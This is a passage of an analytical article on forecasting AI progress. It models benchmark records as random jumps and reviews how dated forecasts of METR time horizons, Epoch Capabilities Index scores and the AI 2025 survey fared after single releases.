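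Records could also cluster if long waits tended to follow other long waits. There is a hint of this in the table, where the three longest waits apart from GPT-4's came in a row, from June 2024 to March 2025. That would happen about one time in forty if the order were random, but people usually notice this sort of pattern only after looking at the data. Across all 16 waits since Claude 3 Opus, the correlation between one wait and the next is 0.20, or 0.04 using ranks instead of days. Since March 2025 it has been −0.22.

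There are too few records to conclude much from any of these numbers. The data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.65, which covers both a mild tendency for long and short waits to alternate and a strong tendency for waits of similar length to cluster. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.2 would require nearly 200 pairs of successive waits. At the pace of ECI records since early 2024, collecting that many would take more than 25 years.

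Adding other benchmarks would help less than one might hope, because a single strong model often sets records on many of them on the same day. Each company's release history may be more useful. If a company releases models at regular intervals while the overall frontier advances irregularly, a forecaster can estimate when each company will probably release its next model, and then separately judge whether that model will be good enough to set a record.

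## How can stepwise progress be modelled?

Most forecasters choose a measure, fit a line to its rise, and solve for the date on which the line reaches the threshold. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind such forecasts, argues that the date means little unless the scores are comparable over time and the error estimate allows for changes in the test itself. The project began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones but became a study of measurement because new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and many observations came from a few sources. Even if the scores were measured perfectly, a fitted line would not show when the next release will come.

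### What a fitted line leaves out

Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to the 13 ECI records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 170 at the start of January 2027. To get a 90% range "for the next model", Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the usual scatter of models around the line. The range shows how good a record-setting model would probably be if one came out on a given day, but not how likely one is to come out.

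On 1 September 2026, the line was at about 165.2 and the bottom of the band was at 161.9. The frontier was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. If nobody had set a new record by 17 September, the frontier would have been below the band, even though no new record had scored lower than predicted. A forecaster predicting the best score as of a fixed date therefore needs a wider range than the band, especially on the low side.

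The slope of a line also combines how often records are set with how much each one adds. A slope of 14.6 points a year could come from gains of 2 points every seven weeks or gains of 7.3 points twice a year. Epoch AI faced a related problem in its April study of acceleration. If the last score is carried forward until the next record, more frequent releases automatically look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with scores interpolated between records, and its main conclusions held.

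### Jumps at random times

A compound Poisson process, in which jumps of random size arrive at random times, is the simplest model that separates the frequency of records from their size. It needs two numbers, the average number of records a year, *r*, and the average jump size, *m*.

A record is equally likely on any day, whatever happened before. The number of records in *T* years, *N*, then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *rT*:

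P(*N* = *k*) = e^(−*rT*) (*rT*)^*k* / *k*!

Jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so the chance that a jump exceeds *x* points is e^(−*x*/*m*), and larger jumps are rarer. The distribution is also memoryless, which means that if a jump exceeds *x*, the part beyond *x* still averages *m*.

Engineers use the same model for wear. *Catastrophic failure and cumulative damage models* (Mohri and Takeshita, 2021) gives the example of a house that survives each of several small earthquakes but collapses once the total damage passes a limit. For AI, releases correspond to the earthquakes, points to the damage, and crossing a capability threshold to the collapse.

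Now take a threshold *b* points above a record that has just come out. To find how many more records it takes to cross, lay the coming jumps end to end along the score scale. Because the jumps are exponential, their end points fall at random along the scale, on average one every *m* points, just as records fall at random along the calendar. The number that land short of the threshold, *M*, is therefore also Poisson, with mean *b*/*m*. The next record crosses. The frontier passes the threshold within *T* years if at least *M* + 1 records arrive in that time, so

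P(crossing within *T* years) = P(*N* > *M*).

A spreadsheet can calculate this by multiplying the probability of each possible value of *M* by the chance of getting more than that many records, then adding up the results.

The average time to cross, which mathematicians call the mean first-passage time, follows directly. It takes *b*/*m* + 1 records on average, and each takes 1/*r* years on average:

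mean time = *b*/(*rm*) + 1/*r*.

The first term is the expected time under a straight-line trend. The second is one extra average wait between releases, because the frontier can pass the threshold only when somebody releases a model.

The standard deviation has two sources. Each wait has a variance of 1/*r*², and there are *b*/*m* + 1 of them on average. The number of waits also varies, with a variance of *b*/*m*, and each extra one adds 1/*r* years. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives

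standard deviation = √(1 + 2*b*/*m*) / *r*.

The overshoot, the distance by which the first model past the threshold exceeds it, averages *m* because jumps are memoryless, meaning that the distance left in a jump does not depend on the distance already covered. *First Passage through a Continuous Barrier* (2026) proves that when a jump carries the process over a barrier, the overshoot does not depend on the level just before the jump. *First passage times over stochastic boundaries for subdiffusive processes* (2019) shows that it does not depend on the crossing time either. In this model, a threshold crossed surprisingly early is therefore no more likely to be exceeded by a wide margin.

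A long jump is more likely than a short one to straddle a given threshold. If the threshold is several jumps away, the jump that crosses it is on average almost twice the usual size. The threshold falls somewhere in the middle of that jump, so the average overshoot is almost one usual jump rather than half of one.

The overshoot also explains the extra wait. The frontier gains *rm* points a year, so it takes 1/*r* years to gain *m* points. A model that lands *m* points past the threshold therefore arrives, on average, 1/*r* years after the line reaches the threshold.

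### Many small jumps or few large ones

The table applies these results to a threshold 10 points away, for two processes that advance at the same average speed. The first resembles the ECI, which has had about 6.9 records a year since o1-mini, averaging 2.15 points each. The second is an imaginary field that depends on a few big advances.

| | Many small jumps | Few large jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year (*r*) | 7.3 | 2 |
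| Average jump (*m*) | 2 points | 7.3 points |
| Average speed | 14.6 points a year | 14.6 points a year |
| Average number of records to cross | 6 | 2.4 |
| Straight line crosses after | 8.2 months | 8.2 months |
| Mean time to cross | 9.9 months | 14.2 months |
| Standard deviation | 5.5 months | 11.6 months |
| Mean overshoot | 2 points | 7.3 points |

Large jumps delay the average crossing by more than four months compared with small ones, but make a very early crossing more likely. A single large jump covers all 10 points a quarter of the time, while a single small one does so less than 1% of the time. The chance of crossing within three months is therefore 14% with few large jumps and 7% with many small ones. Within a year, the chance is 52% with large jumps and 70% with small ones.

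Economists have used such processes to study when a firm should buy new technology. Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, considered a firm that can't undo its choice and knows neither how soon better technology will arrive nor how much better it will be. Dehghani (2014), in *Strategic Technology Adoption under Technological Uncertainty*, modelled the cost of production with the best available technology as a steady decline plus a compound Poisson process with exponential jumps. He noted that a government can fund many separate fields to get more jumps, or spend more on each field to get bigger ones, and that the two policies affect a firm's expected wait differently. In his model, technology can jump over the range in which two rivals would race to adopt it, so one of them may act before technology reaches that range. Both papers look for a firm's best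 policy rather than a date, but Dehghani's finding that technology can skip a range applies to any warning system that relies on seeing AI pass through a particular range of scores.

### Regular releases and steady research

It is reasonable to assume that a record is equally likely on any day when many companies release models independently, because their combined releases come close to a Poisson process even if each company keeps to a regular schedule. But only a few companies compete for the ECI record. If three companies each released a model on an exact cycle of the same length, with starting dates chosen at random, the standard deviation of the gaps between releases would be about 0.7 times the average gap. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson process and has been 0.48 for ECI records since early 2024.

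A renewal process allows for this by drawing each wait independently from whatever distribution fits. For a forecaster who starts just after a record, the mean time to cross the threshold stays at 9.9 months, because the average number of records and the average wait have not changed. If the waits have a spread of 0.48, the standard deviation of the crossing time falls from 5.5 months to 4.2. Perfectly regular releases would still leave 3.7 months, all of it from the uncertain size of the jumps.

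In a renewal process, the time since the last record also affects the forecast. *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (2015) offers a simple version, in which the arrival rate changes if no new technology appears for a while. With the change set at 30 days, the 18 ECI leads since GPT-4 give a rate of about 2 records a year in the first 30 days of a lead and 7 a year afterwards, or 11 if GPT-4's own lead is left out. The expected wait for the next record is therefore shorter a month after the last one than a day after it.

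A more important assumption is that each jump is independent of the progress before it. Under this assumption, one lucky record permanently raises the frontier, and later jumps build on it at the usual pace. If companies instead improve steadily but release the improvements in batches, each record only brings the public frontier up to date, so the frontier crosses the threshold at the first record after underlying progress reaches it.

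With many small jumps, this gives the same mean of 9.9 months and the same mean overshoot of 2 points, but the standard deviation drops from 5.5 months to 1.6. With few large jumps, it drops from 11.6 months to 6. It therefore helps a forecaster more to know whether the jumps are independent or catch up with steady research than to know exactly how regular the releases are.

The ECI offers some evidence of catching up. If we compare each record's jump since o1-mini with the gain expected at 14 points a year since the previous record, a larger jump than expected usually comes before a smaller one, with a correlation of about −0.6 across 11 pairs. Measurement error probably explains part of this, because overestimating one model's score makes its jump look bigger and the next one smaller. The true uncertainty for a 10-point threshold probably lies between the estimates from the two models of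 progress, if the pace stays the same.

### Releases that provoke releases

Companies may also rush out models in response to each other. A Hawkes process represents this by letting each event raise the chance of another for a while:

rate at time *t* = *μ* + the sum of *φ*(*t* − *tᵢ*) over all earlier events.

Here *μ* is a constant background rate, *tᵢ* is the date of an earlier event, and *φ* is the extra rate that event causes, which fades with time. The area under *φ* is the branching ratio, *n*, which is the average number of further events that each event directly causes.

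*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) gives the overall rate of events as *μ*/(1 − *n*). Over a long enough period, the variance of the number of events is 1/(1 − *n*)² times the average, whereas in a Poisson process the two are equal. If every five records triggered one more, the variance would be 56% higher than in a Poisson process with the same overall rate. If every two did, it would be four times as high, and the standard deviation for the 10-point threshold would rise from 5.5 months to roughly 8. The mean would stay the same as long as the overall rate did.

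Hardiman and Bouchaud use this relation to estimate *n* from the number of events in each of many equal periods. The estimate is about 1 − √(average/variance). From April 2024 to June 2026, the quarterly numbers of ECI records were 3, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2. Their average is 1.78 and their variance 0.69, so *n* is about −0.6. A negative *n* is impossible in a process where events can only make further events more likely. Including the four previous quarters, when GPT-4 led almost throughout, raises the estimate to −0.1.

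There is therefore no sign that one record triggers another on this timescale, though nine or 13 quarters are far too few to rule it out. Hardiman and Bouchaud tested their estimate on simulations with 4,500 periods each. With few periods, the counts may all happen to be equal, and the formula then gives minus infinity. They also describe how logging separate trades under one timestamp creates false clusters. An evaluator that dates a batch of models by the day it tested them would create false clusters in the same way. A slow rise in the background rate can also look like triggering.

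*Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) covers a variant in which each event makes another less likely for a while. This variant fits ECI records better than the standard Hawkes model does, because most leads pass their first month without a new record. Companies may still hurry to respond to each other's launches, but a response counts as a record only if it beats the model it responds to.

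Hawkes models are more useful where events are plentiful. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) fits one to AI patent publications in eight areas of technology and allows patents in one area to raise the rate in another. The evidence on major inventions is thinner. *Breaking the waves* tested the old theory that basic innovations come in clusters and found support only for the weakest version, that the number of innovations varies more than a Poisson process would predict.

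### Rare large jumps

If jumps average 2 points, the exponential distribution gives one of more than 10 points about once in 150 records. A new training method could make such jumps much more common. Mohri and Takeshita's analysis suggests a way to include them by allowing two kinds of shock, each with its own frequency and size, such as earthquakes from an ocean trench and from inland faults.

Suppose there are 6.8 ordinary records a year, averaging 1.5 points each, and a new method brings a jump averaging 8.8 points once every two years. Jumps are then as frequent overall, and average progress is as fast, as in the process with many small jumps. The mean time to cross a threshold 10 points away rises only from 9.9 months to 11.0, and its standard deviation from 5.5 to 6.2, but the mean overshoot rises by about two thirds, from 2 points to 3.3.

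For a distant threshold, the mean overshoot is about the average squared jump divided by twice the average jump, whatever the distribution of jumps. For any threshold, it is at most double that value. The 12 ECI jumps after o1-mini give an estimate of 1.6 points and an upper limit of 3.2. But o1's 6-point jump accounts for 45% of the sum of squares, and one more jump of 15 points would raise the estimate to 3.8.

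A few dozen records are too few to show how common such jumps are. If one record in a hundred were a giant leap, a set of 36 records would contain none about 70% of the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), statistical models of past benchmark gains suggest that sudden large improvements are unlikely but can't rule them out, and there is very little evidence either way.

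Waits can have heavy tails as well. Yin and Wang found that long waits, counted in attempts, were common enough that their variance would keep growing as more data came in. In a compound Poisson process, the time to reach a threshold is proportionally less uncertain when the threshold is further away. With many small jumps, the standard deviation of that time is 55% of the mean for a threshold 10 points away and 30% for one 40 points away. Proportional uncertainty did not shrink this way in Yin and Wang's data, because the variance in the number of records grew roughly with the square of the average. If the same held for calendar time, a five-year forecast would be proportionally about as uncertain as a one-year forecast.

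### A changing pace

If records become more frequent, *N* is still Poisson, but its mean is the rate integrated up to the deadline instead of *rT*. *A mechanistic stochastic framework for regulating bacterial cell division* uses this approach to model a cell that divides after enough random bursts, which become more frequent as the cell grows. If the rate of ECI records started at 7.3 a year and rose steadily to twice that over the next year, the mean time to gain 10 points would fall from 9.9 months to about 7.2.

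A sudden change of trend matters more. If progress is linear, a 10-point gain takes 20 months at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, but less than nine months at the reasoning models' rate of 14. Such a change is also hard to detect quickly. If 36 records were split over two equal periods, 12 in the first and 24 in the second would be just enough to suggest a real increase. A split of 16 and 20 would not be enough, even though a 25% faster pace would bring many deadlines forward by a month or more.

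The most extreme version is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models this loop as a series of improvements that each multiply capability by a random factor and arrive faster as capability rises. Capability in the model becomes infinite, and because of the randomness, the date when this happens has a probability distribution rather than a single value. Li and colleagues found the exact form of that distribution for one family of jump sizes.

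Li and colleagues also proved that the uncertainty, as a share of the time remaining, doesn't vanish as the date approaches. In such a world, even a forecaster with the correct model and all its parameters couldn't count on the date becoming clear as it got closer. They stress that these results are not forecasts of real AI development. The results also apply only if the loop is strong enough to run away.

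### Estimating the rate and the jump size

All the figures for the two processes treat *r* and *m* as known, but a forecaster has to estimate both. With 12 records, each estimate has an error of roughly 29% if waits and jumps are exponentially distributed. These errors also make the expected date later, because a true rate 50% below the estimate doubles the wait, while one 50% above it shortens the wait by only a third.

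Suppose a forecaster has seen 12 records from the process with many small jumps, and began with no opinion about the scale of *r* or *m*. The mean time to gain 10 points rises from 9.9 months to 10.8, and the standard deviation from 5.5 months to 7.6. With 48 records the standard deviation would be 5.9 months, but collecting that many would take more than six years, and the pace might change by then. The ECI trend last changed in 2024, with reasoning models, so records from before then add little to an estimate of the current pace.

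A few dozen records are enough to estimate roughly how often records occur and how large the average jump is, and to see whether the waits between them are much more regular than chance would produce. They can show that the pace has doubled, but not exactly when. They are not enough to measure how much one release triggers others or how often giant jumps occur, so a forecaster has to try different assumptions about both and check how much the forecast changes.

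No simple formula covers all these extensions together, but a short simulation does. Each run picks plausible values of *r* and *m*, then draws waits and jumps until the frontier passes the threshold. After thousands of runs, the share that cross before the deadline is the forecast probability of doing so.

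## How have dated forecasts fared when one release moved the frontier?

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, published numerical predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast was 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by 31 December. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by year's end, and Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up recently.

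Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. With almost ten months of the year left, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed that models would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure horizons that long.

### An early release, a faster trend or a noisy measure

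Opus 4.6 might have arrived early on an unchanged trend, progress might have sped up, or METR's estimate might have been too high. The estimate alone was too imprecise to show which explanation was right, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 would have been barely better than Opus 4.5, and at 66 hours it would already have exceeded nearly everything Cotra thought likely for the whole year.

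The interval was so wide because METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR was also more likely to have guessed the human time for long tasks than for short ones. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

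Later releases offer a better test of dated forecasts. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week in that update, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

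The horizon has to double every five months to get from 4 hours 49 minutes in mid-January to 24 hours at the end of December. The table shows when Cotra's forecast, read as a smooth path, would have reached each of METR's later estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | Date of release or test | Date on Cotra's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 February 2026 (release) | 1 August 2026 |
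| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | March 2026 (test) | early October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | by 20 November 2026 (published result) | late April 2027 |

In November the frontier was still at least five months ahead of Cotra's path. If Opus 4.6 had merely come early, the frontier would have stayed near 12 hours until August, and that lead would have disappeared. Measurement error doesn't easily explain the whole lead either. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 matches Cotra's path almost to the day, but the low end for Mythos, 8.5 hours, is about two months ahead of the path. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is harder to compare because METR had added much longer tasks by then.

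The gain lasted, but it isn't clear from three noisy estimates whether it came from a one-off jump or a faster trend. If Opus 4.6 was a one-off jump and progress then continued at the pace Cotra expected, we would see a steady lead of about half a year. A faster trend fits the estimates about as well. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months starting from Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, it would reach 8 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, well inside METR's interval, and 40 hours eleven months after Opus 4.5.

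The same dispute arose over Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the public version. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR argued that a single jump could not account for this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the data well. That slope is still a faster trend, and it is within METR's range.

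Hours of human time may be an uneven scale, but that can't explain the jump from 5 hours to 12. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The easy stretch ends at about 30 minutes, which the best models had passed well before 2026.

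Errors in the human times affect forecasts of the horizon in hours more than forecasts of its doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about those times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 24-hour horizon could really be 10 hours or 55. In March, the median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was just under four months, close to November's 3.6 months, even though traders had already seen Opus 4.6.

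If a work week means 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was better than she thought in March. The result is at her 80th percentile, and one result in five should be higher. Her revised forecast is more likely to be wrong. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months at the November pace, so the forecast would come true only with another jump before the new year, perhaps from a model released in November that METR hasn't yet measured.

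Other forecasters had expected less progress than Cotra. Around the start of February, traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a median forecast of about 20 hours and a 14% chance of more than 40. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* had given a 15% chance that any model released by the end of August would have a horizon of 16 hours or more. METR's estimate for Mythos, from a test five months before that cutoff, reached 16 hours.

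### Three hours at 80% reliability

Forecasters also predicted the 80% time horizon, which is easier to measure because it involves shorter tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, asked what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and 3 among the public. The best model at the time had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours.

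In May, Blockchain News reported that Mythos had reached a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was 24 minutes short of the superforecasters' median and 18 minutes short of the experts', and beat only the public's, although the article described it as matching the superforecasters' median. The horizon had doubled, which was about 86% of the growth that superforecasters expected (counted in doublings), and more than seven months of the year remained. The superforecasters had underestimated the pace, or at least how soon the next big release would come, but their forecast for the year had not been proved wrong within a few weeks.

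A question with a fixed threshold turns this small difference into a Yes or a No. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* asked whether METR would estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026, and traders put the chance at 86% in April. Mythos cleared the threshold by six minutes, or about 3%. A correction like the one METR had made to its 50% horizons in March could have put the estimate back below three hours. If the threshold had been 3.5 hours, Mythos would not have resolved the question Yes, even though a forecaster would have learned the same thing about AI progress.

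### The AI 2025 survey

A survey of forecasts for 2025 seems to show that one big release need not ruin a year-long forecast. AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. About three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored far above the previous records on two of the survey's five benchmarks. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

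| Benchmark | Best score at the start | With o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

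Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was 7 points too high, and two were too low by 13 and 20 points. The 13-point error was on OSWorld, and it doubled to that size when Epoch AI revised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. The 20-point error was on Cybench. AI Digest had told respondents that the best score was 35% because it didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which may account for part of the error.

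The median FrontierMath forecast came within a point of the final result, but this is misleading because the survey happened to mix two inaccurate groups of forecasts in the right proportions. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's score had already beaten the median of the forecasts made before its announcement. Epoch AI puts that earlier median about 30 points below the final result, or roughly 11%, and the median after the announcement about 10 points above it, or roughly 51%.

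After o3, forecasters also raised their expectations by more than the jump. The best score rose by 22 points and the median forecast by about 40. Forecasters were right to treat o3's gain as permanent, but they also expected about 27 more points by the end of the year, and scores rose by only 17. The gap is smaller if we start from Epoch AI's own test of o3, where its best score was 18.7%, instead of OpenAI's 24%. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had made the same mistake, predicting in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50%. Cotra's move from 24 hours to more than 100 after one release looks similar.

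Some expected jumps never come. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate but involved no very large jumps, and no model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later. Cases like this get less attention than forecasts exceeded by a new model within three weeks, so a collection of famous misses will make forecasters look more cautious than they are.

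The survey also asked about risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework, which are closer to the thresholds that trigger safeguards. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium during 2025, and 65% for the same change in model autonomy. OpenAI had made both changes by April. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI assigned that rating too. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help people without much training.

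The worst numerical miss was on revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue can grow without a model setting a new benchmark record, so choosing a measure that doesn't move in jumps would not by itself make forecasting easy.

### Does a year average the jumps out?

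The ECI scores from March 2023 to June 2026 allow a direct check. The table shows how much the frontier rose in the three months and the twelve months to the end of each quarter, based on the scores in Epoch AI's September table.

| Period ending | Gain over 3 months | Gain over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| June 2024 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| September 2024 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| December 2024 | 6.0 | 16.5 |
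| March 2025 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| June 2025 | 2.9 | 17.5 |
| September 2025 | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| December 2025 | 5.1 | 12.4 |
| March 2026 | 3.5 | 13.9 |
| June 2026 | 3.9 | 15.0 |

Measuring gains over a year averages out ordinary jumps. In the last six rows whose three-month gains exclude the first two reasoning models, the largest gain was about two and a half times the smallest. The last three yearly gains also exclude those models, and the largest was only about 20% above the smallest. These years overlap, though, so they are far from three separate tests.

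Very large jumps and changes of pace do not average out over a year. At the end of March 2024, a forecaster who expected the next year's gain to match the last year's would have predicted 0.3 points, but the frontier gained 18.1. The first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, accounted for 70% of that gain.

The results are similar in the model with many small jumps. If each jump is independent of earlier progress, the expected gain is 3.7 points over three months, with a standard deviation of 3.8, and 14.6 points over a year, with a standard deviation of 7.6. The standard deviation therefore falls from about the size of the expected gain to about half of it. If releases only catch up with steady research, the standard deviation over a year is about 2 points. Even then, one release just before a deadline can account for most of a forecaster's error.

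Cotra's other January forecast was a top ECI score of 169 at the end of 2026, almost exactly what the then-current score of 154 and the recent pace of 15.5 points a year implied. In late October the top score was 169, matching her forecast. On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the forecast, though Epoch AI's change of method that month may account for a point or so of the difference.

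In the 2025 survey, respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about 81% of these ranges did across the five benchmarks. This seems like better evidence for year-long forecasts, but the hundreds of guesses covered only five results, which depended on many of the same models. Gemini 3 Pro set the final RE-Bench score, and Claude Opus 4.5 set the final Cybench score. Both models came out in the second half of November, so a deadline at the start of that month could have lowered two of the five results.

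Individual track records are also too short to help much. Cotra came third out of the 421 respondents. She overestimated nearly every benchmark in 2025 and underestimated both the time horizon and the ECI in 2026. That change could reflect a shift in the pace of progress or just the luck of when companies released their models.

If every pair of *n* results has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as

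*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. It takes about 30 independent questions to tell reliably whether forecasters' 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time or only 60%. At 1.7 a year, a survey like this one would have to run for about 18 years.

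## How sensitive is a forecast question to its deadline, and how should it be written?

The table shows the chance that the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) crosses a threshold 10 points above a record that has just come out, by each of five deadlines. Every column assumes an average pace of 14.6 points a year. As before, small jumps average 2 points and come 7.3 times a year, and large ones average 7.3 points and come twice a year. The last column assumes that research advances steadily and each release only brings the public frontier up to date.

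| Deadline | Straight line | Many small jumps | Few large jumps | Small jumps, steady research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | No | 7% | 14% | 0% |
| 6 months | No | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| 9 months | Yes | 50% | 40% | 38% |
| 12 months | Yes | 70% | 52% | 90% |
| 18 months | Yes | 92% | 70% | over 99% |

Large jumps make an early crossing more likely because a single one can be enough. In any three months there is a 39% chance of at least one large jump, and a quarter of large jumps cover all 10 points. With small jumps, crossing takes six records on average, and usually fewer than two arrive in three months.

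The advantage reverses by a late deadline, when the process with few large jumps is the less likely of the two to have crossed the threshold. It goes a whole year without a record 14% of the time, and in another 20% of years it produces a single record that is too small. Other years bring far more progress than the threshold requires, but a model that gains 20 points counts no more than one that gains 10. A little after six months, the two processes are about equally likely to have crossed.

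Extending the deadline from six months to nine adds about 8 percentage points per month to the chance of reaching the threshold if progress comes in small jumps, and about 4 if it comes in large ones. The deadline matters far more if research advances steadily. Moving it from nine months to ten then raises the chance from 38% to 66%.

Small changes to the threshold have similar effects. With many small jumps and a nine-month deadline, raising the threshold from 10 points to 11 lowers the chance from 50% to 44%, about as much as moving the deadline three weeks earlier. Even the choice between "at least" and "above" can matter. Epoch AI fixed GPT-5 at exactly 150, so on the current scale the frontier reached 150 on 7 August 2025 but didn't rise above it until GPT-5 Pro came out two months later.

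### One release near the deadline

Forecasters often expect a particular model at a particular time of year. Suppose they agree that the next big model will cross the threshold and is equally likely to come out on any day of the eight weeks centred on the deadline. The chance of Yes is then 50%. If the deadline were two weeks later, six of the eight weeks would fall before it and the chance would be 75%. If the deadline were two weeks earlier, the chance would be 25%.

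In general, if the release could come on any day in a period of *W* weeks centred on the original deadline, moving the deadline by *d* weeks changes the chance from ½ to

½ + *d*/*W*,

as long as the new deadline is still within the period. With a 16-week period, the same two weeks would add only 12.5 points. If the model had only an 80% chance of crossing the threshold, the eight-week example would go from 40% to 60%.

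Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a new ECI record arrived within the next two weeks on 27% of days, and within the next 30 days on 55%. Extending a typical question's deadline by either period would have changed its answer less often than that, because most of those records would not have crossed any given threshold.

The release of GPT-5.6 came close to the two-week example. Before OpenAI had announced the model, traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events, gave a launch between 22 and 28 June 2026 an 83% chance, according to OraCore's *GPT-5.6 looks like a fix-and-upgrade release*. On 26 June, OpenAI released a restricted preview, reportedly for about 20 companies that the US government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned a broader launch but changed course at the government's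 request, according to Smol AI (2026). The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* reproduces the rules of a Polymarket question, which required the model to be open to the public. An open beta or open waiting list would have counted, but a closed beta or private access would not. Under those rules, the answer was No for a 30 June deadline and Yes for a 31 July deadline. Forecasters who knew how good the model was and when OpenAI meant to launch it could still have got the June question wrong.

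The answer also depended on the model's name. Under the same rules, GPT-5.7 or a cheap "mini" version would have counted as GPT-5.6, but a model called GPT-6 would not have. OpenAI could therefore have changed the answer from Yes to No by calling the same model GPT-6.

### Which date counts?

A single advance can have several dates, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and added the result to its public page on 8 May. Under the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, private access to Mythos did not count as a release. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, according to Orrery (2026). A question about whether AI would reach a 16-hour time horizon by the end of April could resolve Yes if judged by the test date and No if judged by the publication date.

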